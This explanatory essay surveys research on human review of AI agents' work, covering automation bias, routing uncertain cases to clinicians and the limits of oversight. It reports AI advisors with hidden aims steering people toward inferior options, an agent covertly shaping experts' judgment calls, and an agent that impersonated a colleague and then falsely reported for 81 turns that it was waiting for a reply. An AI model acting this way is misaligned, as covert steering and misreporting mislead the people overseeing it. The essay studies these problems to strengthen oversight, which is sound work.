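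When clinicians saw the deferral message, they failed to treat 42% of the conditions that patients had, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. The AI typically deferred on one possible diagnosis, such as pneumonia, while still giving predictions for others. Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, or concentrated on the diagnoses the AI did mention. They missed more treatments even though they had to tick a box confirming that they understood the message. The rate of missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

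### Deciding case by case

Organisations can decide for each escalated case whether to show the reviewer the AI's answer. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) trained a system to predict when the answer would help, using existing data on two tasks in which a person always makes the final decision. When people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, showing the AI's answer every time lowered their accuracy from about 79% to 76%. Showing a short list of likely labels raised accuracy from about 77% to 85% when people labelled noisy images, though the results with and without help came from separate studies.

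Showing people the AI's answer on only the emails it was least sure about never did better than showing them no answers at all. Giacchetta and colleagues point out that the AI's uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not how much the answer would help the person. Their system instead compared people's expected error rates with and without the answer. It reached about 81% accuracy on the emails by showing the answer on no more than roughly 30% of them.

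They then compared this system with letting people request the AI's answer themselves, in experiments with 545 people. On the images, people were right 80% of the time when the system decided what to show and 77% when they decided for themselves. On the emails, people did about equally well either way. They followed 96% of the email answers they had requested but only 85% of those that appeared without a request, though most of the answers were correct. Reviewers may therefore make less use of an agent's opinion when they didn't ask for it, even if it is useful.

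An employer could collect the data for such a system by showing the clerk the agent's answer on a random half of the claims it escalates. If the employer later learned which claims were genuine, it could compare the clerk's accuracy with and without the answers. This would test whether this agent's answers help this clerk, which the fact-checking and camera-trap results can't show.

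## Experts reviewing the work of AI agents

The term "automation bias" comes from research on aircraft cockpits. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what pilots do when a computer monitors the instruments for them and recommends actions. In one experiment, airline pilots in a simulator saw a false warning of an engine fire. Pilots shut down the engine even though no other instrument showed a fire, and many later remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed.

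The cockpit researchers distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both with students in a simplified flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and the others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although accurate gauges contradicted it. These figures cover only the few events on which the aid failed, so they don't measure its effect on a whole flight.

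Reviewers of escalated cases can make both commission and omission errors. Suppose an agent passes an expense claim to a clerk with the note "refuse, hotel over the limit". The clerk makes a commission error if they refuse the claim without noticing that the limit is higher in that city, and an omission error if they check the hotel bill carefully but miss a duplicate taxi receipt. Omission errors are probably easier to make when the reviewer has to check dozens of steps from an hour of an agent's work instead of a single claim.

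### An agent that takes sides at random

Many steps in an agent's work are judgment calls with no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the analysis while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomized trial (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, October 2026). They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of estimating an intervention's effects) to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

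The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3–4% but hadn't defined productivity. The analysts faced four decisions along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options:

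| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

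A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for its side, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly supported the other option.

A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, and analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent opposed it (86% versus 14%, if they would otherwise have split evenly).

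When the agent disagreed with a side an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with about 7% when the agent agreed. The 60% figure probably rests on few decisions. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. The analyst could therefore have stated a view first in at most 46 of the 200 decisions, and the agent would have opposed about half of those.

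In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. They therefore seem to have deferred mostly because they had no view yet and adopted the first one they heard, and only rarely because they lost an argument.

### What the analysts said afterwards

When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The analysts generally left out its role even though they remembered most of their decisions accurately. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

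This happens without AI too. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment that gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The two groups followed the listed prices equally closely. The students admitted it, but the estate agents mostly said they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

An explanation that leaves out the agent may still be honest. Someone persuaded by a good argument can fairly give it as their reason, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. But the result means that an employer can't measure an agent's influence by asking reviewers how much they relied on it.

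The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 points, which was not statistically significant. The agent may still have shaped the recommendation through the four earlier decisions. Its preferences on those alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

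The trial used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had two years of experience or less. The agent was also told to take a side, unlike most agents. Without those instructions, though, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so an ordinary agent can strongly favor certain options too.

### Deference when there is no right answer

Both options were defensible in every case, so an analyst who followed the agent wasn't making a mistake. The 86% therefore measures deference and can't be compared with the 65% from the flight simulator, where the students had gauges that showed the instruction was wrong.

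The trial's limited evidence on error favours the agent. Eleven of the 61 recruits chose to work without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 55% of the analyses done without AI (about six of 11) had severe flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it (about three of 50). The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes compared with 90. People who turn down an AI agent may differ from those who accept one, so the agent may not account for the whole difference. But an employer who kept the agent away from its experts to protect their independence could easily end up with worse analyses.

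The trial suggests a limit on how much review can achieve, because a reviewer can't correct more answers than they change. On the 200 hard cases from the opening example, where the agent is right 66% of the time, a reviewer who changes 14% of its answers can raise accuracy to at most 80%, even if every change corrects a mistake. If the reviewer changed answers to yes-or-no questions at random, accuracy would fall by about 4.5 points. Real reviewers presumably change wrong answers more often than right ones, but the trial included no wrong answers, so it can't show how much more often.

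People often escalate judgment calls for reasons other than accuracy. The cooperative would want a person to choose between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost because the choice depends on what its members care about. If that person adopts the agent's preference, the agent has still made the decision, and the review has only taken up an expert's time. If many reviewers use the same agent, their agreement is weak evidence that the choice was sound, because they may all have adopted its default.

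In another 2026 experiment, Sabour, Liu and 14 colleagues gave 233 people AI advice on everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones, so the experiment measured error as well as deference. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that AI advisors with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option raised preference for it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Most participants still called these advisors helpful. The participants weren't reviewing work in their own field, and the advisors were trying to mislead them, so professionals checking an honest agent would probably do better. Still, being able to tell that an option is worse doesn't reliably protect people from an advisor that argues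 for it.

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the expert's view first, but they tested neither idea. Asking first resembles the microloan experiment in which evaluators decided alone before they saw the algorithm's answer. The 60% who switched in that experiment suggest that experts may not keep to their stated view once the agent disagrees. An organisation could also use the trial's method to measure deference without knowing any right answers. It would randomly vary which of two defensible options the agent recommends and count how often reviewers' choices change with it.

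### Checking an agent that uses a web browser

Factual tasks have right answers, so reviewers' mistakes on them are easier to count. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a research system that carries out tasks in a web browser. The system keeps a record, or trace, of its plan and actions, with screenshots of the pages it visited. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

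In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Together, person and agent failed one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The aquarium failures show that a small error can be decisive. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right total. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay less, and only two participants noticed.

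People who notice a mistake don't always correct it. Half of the participants affected by the problem with the estimated price spotted it, but none corrected it.

Some participants saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

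The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. On wrong answers, participants reached the correct verdict 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But the flowchart also seems to have a real weakness, because people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a summary of the plan wouldn't show that mistake.

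### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers built an interface based on the specification. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with the standard display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

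| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

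Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but they did not catch more errors. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants had rejected with the standard display.

The change in confidence may matter more than the time saved. Participants using the standard display were clearly less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so an employer could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. That difference disappeared with the new interface.

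One likely cause is that the researchers marked the requirements according to the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark. The check mark was based only on the agent's claim, but the participants may have treated it as separate evidence, much as the radiologists counted an AI's reading of an X-ray in addition to their own.

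These results are tentative because the study had only 12 participants. The estimated gain in speed is compatible with no gain, and the rise in confidence on missed errors is only just distinguishable from zero. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so the 13 of 24 may be higher than reviewers would achieve at work.

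If reviewers repaired every error they caught, these numbers would give k = 54% and f = 8% for the standard display. Review would then reduce error only where the agent is wrong on more than about 13% of cases. The true threshold could be quite different, because the false-override rate is based on only two rejected answers and the aquarium task suggests that reviewers repair fewer errors than they catch.

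### Mistakes early in a long run

A reviewer who reads only an agent's final answer sees the work long after most mistakes have happened. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the causes of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent AI systems. The median mistake happened 18% of the way through the run, and the failure typically became visible much later.

In one run from another public collection, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who saw only the last report would think a colleague was slow to answer.

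In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fixed it.

These results are evidence against relying on an agent to escalate its own mistakes, because an agent that overlooks contrary evidence is unlikely to report low confidence. They also suggest that a reviewer with access to the full record could catch many failures. But Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so we don't know how often successful runs contain similar contradictions, and a reviewer who investigated every one might waste a lot of time or overturn good work. Another limitation is that an AI model did the annotation, although the researchers could compare its results with human labels for most runs.

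In 26 of 58 failed runs by one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software, rather than any agent, produced the final answer. A reviewer wouldn't be able to tell this from the answer itself.

Reviewers of coding agents also take shortcuts that would miss early mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and are usually sensible, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or when the tests don't cover the part that is wrong.

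### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems come not only from poor displays but also from working with agents, which gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. Good oversight takes knowledge of the subject, awareness of what the agent has done so far, and sustained attention. People end up least prepared to step in when it matters most, because agents reduce their practice at finding and weighing evidence, produce material faster than anyone can read it, and interrupt for approval so often that people stop considering each request.

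The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add a danger specific to AI. Developers train models partly on human feedback, so the judgments of worn-down overseers could shape the next models. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses and better support for attention, and employers to rotate reviewers and preserve their skills.

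The argument combines three effects that last for different lengths of time. One is that attention can fade within a session, as it did for the paid testers of Claude Code, who caught fewer dangerous commands after fifty or more prompts. A break or a shorter queue might fix that.

People can also fail to understand a piece of work because they didn't do it themselves, so even reviewers with all the necessary skill may be in a poor position to judge it. *Schwächt KI die Coding-Skills?* (Dobler, 2026) reports an Anthropic study in which developers who had AI help understood their code 17% less well. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more work to it completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions.

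The most serious effect would be a lasting loss of skill, which is harder to establish. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of "deskilling" from sustained AI use, but some of their other evidence is only loosely connected to oversight. They cite early findings that people who write essays with a language model show less brain connectivity, but we can't infer from this whether those people would catch fewer mistakes. Measuring a lasting loss requires testing people without AI before and after months of using it, or comparing them with similar colleagues who never used it.

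### When experts do catch mistakes

Experts sometimes correct machines well. In the study by Ma and colleagues, people with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, though they finished less of the task. The child-welfare screeners who resisted a tool's wrong scores are another example. They had learned their job before the tool arrived.

Experts seem to help most by finding where a problem lies. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* on an experiment by the economist Alexis Akira Toda with economic theory papers. In that experiment, AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw but couldn't yet reliably replace human judgment in finding one. When an agent escalates only the steps it is unsure about, this division of labour is partly reversed, because the agent decides where the expert should look.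 Experts keep more of their advantage in finding problems if they can search the agent's whole record.

These successes involved factual errors, which usually contradict something, such as a price on a website or a family's record, and an expert is more likely to recognise the contradiction. Expertise doesn't alert a reviewer to an agent's defensible preference, because there is no contradiction to notice. This may explain the result of the coin-flip trial, in which IT之家 reports that neither experience nor education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. Even against errors, expertise isn't complete protection. The Transmitter cites a study of 50 mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

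Evidence that reviewers have successfully corrected agents' mistakes weakens the claim that people can't oversee agents, but it doesn't refute the prediction that they will get worse at it. Most of these reviewers presumably learned their subject without an agent. Someone who starts a career by approving an agent's work might never gain the same knowledge.

Escalation could improve or worsen reviewers' skill and attention. A clerk who decides only difficult claims gets more practice with them than one who mostly approves routine payments, and is less likely to stop paying attention. But new clerks usually learn on routine claims, which the agent now settles alone. An employer could give every reviewer a random sample of easy and hard cases to decide without seeing the agent's answer. This would keep their skills in use, and comparing their results from year to year would show whether their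 accuracy was falling.

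## Sending a clinical agent's uncertain cases to review

Before deploying an agent, an organisation has to estimate how much human review the agent will need. In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies training data for them, published a method for this called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). Chatrath and colleagues applied it to 16 agent systems, each of which audited the same 750 patient cases.

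### Choosing a threshold and testing it

For each case, the agent gets a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the time of the scan, check how well the kidneys worked beforehand, look at later blood tests and rule out patients who were already on dialysis. It then answers "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", and gives its confidence as a percentage. An answer is right if it matches the reference verdict, which is sometimes "lack of data".

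The routing rule is a single confidence threshold. Answers at or above it stand, and answers below it go to a clinician. READY sets and checks the threshold in five steps:

1. Split the cases at random into 375 for tuning and 375 for testing.
2. On the tuning cases, find the threshold that sends the fewest cases to review while reaching the target accuracy plus a margin of 5 percentage points.
3. Fix that threshold and apply it to the test cases.
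4. Calculate the accuracy of agent and reviewers together with the formula from the opening section, along with a lower bound that allows for chance in the agent's results.
5. Declare the system qualified only if the lower bound reaches the target.

Separate test cases matter because the threshold that performs best on the tuning cases does so partly by luck. Chatrath and colleagues tried 31 accuracy targets on each of the 16 systems. With the 5-point margin, 95% of the resulting thresholds qualified on the test cases, compared with 46% without the margin.

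GLM-5.2, one of the systems, failed to meet a target of 76% even though its estimated accuracy was 76.2%, because the lower bound was 72.5%. Its threshold sent only 10.9% of the test cases to review, so even perfect reviewers would have seen too few cases for it to pass.

### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the tuning cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of the test cases to review, while Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. An organisation that chose between them on accuracy alone could end up sending about a third more cases to review.

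Chatrath and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each system's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Sonnet 5 scored 0.681 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.601.

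Across the 16 systems, the AUROC ranged from 0.563 to 0.711 and barely correlated with accuracy (−0.12). Qwen-3.7-Plus had the highest AUROC but one of the lowest accuracies, 66.4%. Sixteen systems are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but they show that an accurate agent can be bad at ranking its own errors.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were nearly tied on the tuning cases, but the paper's breakdown of the test cases by verdict implies that Sonnet 5 alone got 75.2% of those right and GPT-5.4 alone got 69.3%. Sonnet 5's better result on the test cases therefore isn't due only to better-ranked confidence.

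The gap also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, Sonnet 5 needs 41.6% of cases reviewed and GPT-5.4 needs 68.8%. If reviewers are never wrong, the shares are 25.6% and 27.2%. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, the shares are 41.6% and 46.9% if an answer counts as right only when the agent also reached it without a serious procedural flaw.

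A higher AUROC doesn't always mean less review at a given target, because a threshold can only fall between confidence values the agent outputs. MiniMax-M3 and Qwen-3.7-Plus were equally accurate on the tuning cases, and MiniMax had the lower AUROC, but reaching the target required reviewing 33.9% of its cases, compared with 61.9% of Qwen's. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

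Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values across all its answers. The only threshold that met its target on the tuning cases was one that sent every case to a clinician.

### Errors that stated confidence misses

In the published figures, Sonnet 5 made 93 errors on the 375 test cases. Its confidence threshold escalated 111 cases, which contained 50 of those errors, compared with about 28 expected in a random 111. The agent was confident in the other 43 wrong answers, so no reviewer would have seen them. Even if reviewers had answered every escalated case correctly, the system's accuracy would have been only 88.5%.

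Stated confidence was also far too high on some kinds of answer. The table gives averages over all 16 systems on the test cases.

| Agent's answer | Stated confidence | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 89.4% | 85.6% |
| No | 89.1% | 65.7% |
| Lack of data | 83.9% | 54.4% |
| Medically ambiguous | 79.7% | 33.6% |

The agent's "no" answers had almost the same confidence as its "yes" answers but were wrong more than twice as often. Chatrath and colleagues also tested a rule that sent every "lack of data" and "medically ambiguous" answer to review, regardless of confidence, and applied a confidence threshold to the rest. This rule sent slightly fewer cases to review on average than the threshold alone (48.9% against 53.0%), although they had included it as an example of what not to do. They expected it to waste reviewers' time because such answers can be right and don't by themselves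 call for review. Using both the kind of answer and the confidence to choose cases for review seems sensible, although clinicians may also find the ambiguous cases hard.

Raising the confidence threshold below which an agent's answers go to review normally makes the remaining answers more accurate. Doku (2026) proved in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that this holds at every step only if no confidence band is more accurate than the answers above it. Suppose an agent is right on 85% of the answers it gives with 80–90% confidence, but on only 80% of those with higher confidence. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% would then send the more accurate group to review and keep the less accurate one.

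Doku found that confidence worked well when the uncertainty came from missing data, such as a new customer with no history, and less well when circumstances had changed. When Doku split film ratings by date, a confidence score based on the number of past ratings broke the condition as often as random choice did. Credit models may have had the same problem when the pandemic began. Measuring how much several models disagreed, or how recent the data were, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

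### No clinician reviewed the cases

No clinician reviewed the escalated cases in READY, so the results depend on an assumed accuracy for human review. Chatrath and colleagues state that they assumed review would end in the right answer 90% of the time. They also tried other values, but only from 80% to 100%.

Sonnet 5 answered 264 cases without review and got 221 right. If reviewers got only 90% of the other 111 cases right, they would add about 100 correct answers, for a total of about 321 out of 375. The table keeps the same threshold and varies only the reviewers' accuracy.

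| Reviewers' accuracy | Accuracy of the whole system | Change from Sonnet 5 alone | Lower bound | Qualifies at 76%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.6% | +10.4 points | 82.6% | Yes |
| 70% | 79.7% | +4.5 points | 76.7% | Yes |
| 50% | 73.7% | −1.5 points | 70.8% | No |

Review adds errors if reviewers are right on only 50% of the escalated cases. Sonnet 5 was right on 282 of the test cases overall, so it must have been right on 61 of the 111 it escalated, or 55%. Reviewers have to beat this accuracy, e, to reduce error.

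The same calculation works for the other systems. At the 76% target, the 15 agents other than Gemini-3.1-Pro, which escalated everything, were right on 44% to 62% of the cases they escalated. Clinicians who are right on two-thirds of such cases would therefore improve on all 15, and that standard is much easier to meet than 90%.

READY reports a different minimum, the lowest review accuracy at which the system still qualifies. This is 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4, and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna, so Luna's system doesn't qualify if review accuracy is more than one percentage point below the assumed 90%. Reviewers who are 60% accurate would raise the accuracy of Sonnet 5's system to 76.7%, but it wouldn't qualify because the lower bound would still be below 76%.

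Assuming a fixed accuracy for clinicians also removes the selection effect. If clinicians are right on 90% of any set of cases, however hard, and no agent is that accurate on the answers it keeps, then sending more cases to review always raises accuracy. Accuracy is highest when clinicians review everything, and the threshold only saves money. That is why every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to review when the target was 85%. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the escalated cases may be harder and that review accuracy may change with the threshold, but their calculations don't account for this.

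Clinicians could plausibly do better or worse than 55%. They know medicine and can spot an agent's misreading of a chart, but an auditor who rereads an old record knows nothing about the patient beyond what it contains. In the fact-checking experiment, people who could search the web were about 3.5 points more accurate than the AI on the cases it was unsure of. If clinicians had the same advantage over Sonnet 5, they would raise the whole system's accuracy from 75.2% to 76.2%, and the system would not qualify.

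### Comparing the reviewer with the agent

A confidence threshold uses only the agent's chance of being right. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of being right on each of two cases, while a clinician has an 85% chance on one and a 50% chance on the other. A threshold treats the two cases alike, although escalating the second one would do harm. Learning to defer takes the reviewer into account:

escalate if P(reviewer is right | case) > P(agent is right | case)

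Under this rule, an agent that is 85% likely to be right should still hand over a case that the reviewer is almost certain to get right.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, credit the original formulation to Madras and colleagues (2018), who showed that a system can become fairer and more accurate if it accounts for the expert's strengths and biases when it decides what to hand over. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then derived a practical way to train a model that follows the rule. They gave the model one extra option, "defer", alongside the possible answers. The model divides a total of 1 among all the options, and training adjusts these shares to minimise

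−log p(right answer) − r · log p(defer)

Here r is 1 if the expert got the training case right and 0 otherwise. The first term increases the share of the right answer, and the second increases the share of "defer" only on cases the expert got right. With enough data, each answer's share becomes proportional to its chance of being right, and the share of "defer" to the expert's chance of being right. Choosing the option with the largest share then applies the rule.

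For example, suppose "yes" is right for 60% of cases like this one, "no" is right for 40%, and the expert is right on 70%. Dividing each figure by their sum, 170%, gives shares of about 35% for "yes", 24% for "no" and 41% for deferring. The model defers because that share is the largest.

To train such a model, a hospital needs clinicians' answers to many cases with known correct answers. A confidence threshold is easier to set up because it needs no data about reviewers, but without that data it can't avoid sending them cases they are more likely than the agent to get wrong.

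Private information is also a problem for the rule. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the router, the part of the system that assigns cases, makes the best choices only if it can tell where the human is more accurate and where the AI is. It doesn't need exact probabilities. But the finer the human's expertise, the more detail the router needs about it, and a router that captured all of it might make the human unnecessary.

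If the human knows things that the system can't observe, the router has to rely on the human's average accuracy over cases it can't tell apart. Suppose 100 patients have identical records. The doctor has learned something decisive from 30 of them and is right in 95% of those cases, but in only half of the other 70. The doctor's average is 63.5%. If the agent is right 65% of the time, the router leaves all 100 cases with the agent, which gets 65 right. If the router could identify those 30 patients, it would send only them to the doctor, and the doctor and agent together would get about 74 cases right.

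The best reason to involve a doctor is that the doctor may have information the agent lacks, but the router can't detect when that is the case. It might help to let doctors claim cases they know something about, in addition to receiving the ones the agent is unsure of. This would work only if doctors claimed the right cases, and research on "broken-leg" exceptions, where people override a model because of a fact it lacks, suggests that many doctors would claim more than they should.

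### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

Most work on learning to defer treats the expert's accuracy as fixed, but people can become less accurate as they tire. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. A router trained on a clinician's average accuracy would send them too many cases late in the morning and too few early on.

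Mou and colleagues trained a router that uses a case's position in the working session and the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. They tested it on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. Accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with ordinary learning to defer. When they replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. The router also did better on chest X-rays, but for that test they simulated the radiologist and exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

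Nearly all of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Hiding the expert's recent results from the router lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. These results mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit by knowing when its reviewers tend to tire, without keeping a running score on each person. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such scores to monitor workers.

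The router can estimate a clinician's current performance only from the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases to a tired clinician, it gets no data showing that the clinician has recovered. Occasionally sending a case that the router would otherwise keep fixes this.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of exploration into the routing rule. Its system handles experts whose availability changes, and after each case it learns only whether the answer it used was right. It usually takes the option that looks best, but with a small probability it chooses at random among all the possible answers and available experts. Under certain assumptions, its total extra loss compared with the best fixed rule grows no faster than the number of cases to the power of 2/3. The bound on the average extra loss per case therefore halves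 each time the number of cases grows eightfold, so the learning can be slow.

Because a hospital would not want software to pick a diagnosis at random, it could randomize only whether a clinician reviews the case. This would provide the same kind of information about the clinician.

### Asking for a fact instead of a decision

An agent that lacks one piece of information can ask a person for it and then decide, without handing over the whole case. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask*, the machine has only a patient's vital signs, the doctor has only the patient's history, and the right diagnosis depends on both. The four combinations of vital signs and history are equally common, so either one deciding alone would do no better than a coin toss. Asking the doctor for the history doubles the machine's accuracy.

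| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal vital signs | Diagnosis 1 | Diagnosis 3 |
| Abnormal vital signs | Diagnosis 2 | Diagnosis 4 |

If the vital signs are normal, the machine can narrow the diagnosis to 1 or 3 but has to guess between them, so it is right half the time. A doctor who hears history A can narrow it to 1 or 2 and is also right half the time. The vital signs don't predict when the doctor will guess correctly, so every routing rule is right 50% of the time. Even a router that always chose a correct answer when either the machine or the doctor had one would reach only 75% if they guessed independently, because both would be wrong a quarter of the time.

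If the machine queries the doctor about which history the patient gave, it has both facts and is right every time. The doctor supplies only one fact, which probably also takes less time than making a diagnosis.

The paper's rule for when to ask a doctor for a fact differs from the rule for deferring. The machine asks in the cases where having the fact would most reduce its expected error, up to a fixed budget of questions. A doctor can therefore be worth asking even if they would make a worse decision than the machine.

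The gains were smaller on real images. The researchers used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each checked for four conditions by at least three physicians, and simulated an expert from the physicians' answers. When the expert gave only a verdict of healthy or not healthy, asking did no better than deferring. When the machine instead received the share of physicians who had seen each condition, accuracy was up to 5 points higher than with deferring.

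That gain came when the machine consulted the expert on about 90% of cases, and the combination beat both the expert alone and the machine alone only at 95% or more. The richer answer also drew on several physicians' opinions, which one clinician couldn't provide. The experiment therefore supports asking for more detailed information, but it doesn't show that a few well-chosen questions can replace most of the review.

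The clinical audit is a natural place to test this. The systems answered "lack of data" in about one case in seven. When that answer is correct, rereading the record won't produce the missing information, but a clinician who treated the patient might know it. READY can accommodate agents that request more evidence before they answer, but Chatrath and colleagues didn't test any, because each reply would change what the agent does next and they would have had to rerun the cases.

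### Measuring the gain from review

READY allows an organisation to replace the assumed 90% with measured results. To find out whether review reduces error, it could run a randomised test on the cases its agent escalates:

1. Save the agent's answer and confidence on every escalated case before a reviewer sees it.
2. Assign each escalated case at random to review or to no review. Without review, the agent's answer stands.
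3. Establish the right answers later from what happened, using people who don't know which cases had a review.
4. Subtract the share of right answers in the group without review from the share in the group with review.

The result estimates h − e, the gain per escalated case. Multiplying that gain by the share of cases the agent escalates gives the effect on the whole system. Sonnet 5 escalated 29.6% of cases, so a gain of 10 points per escalated case would raise overall accuracy by about 3 points.

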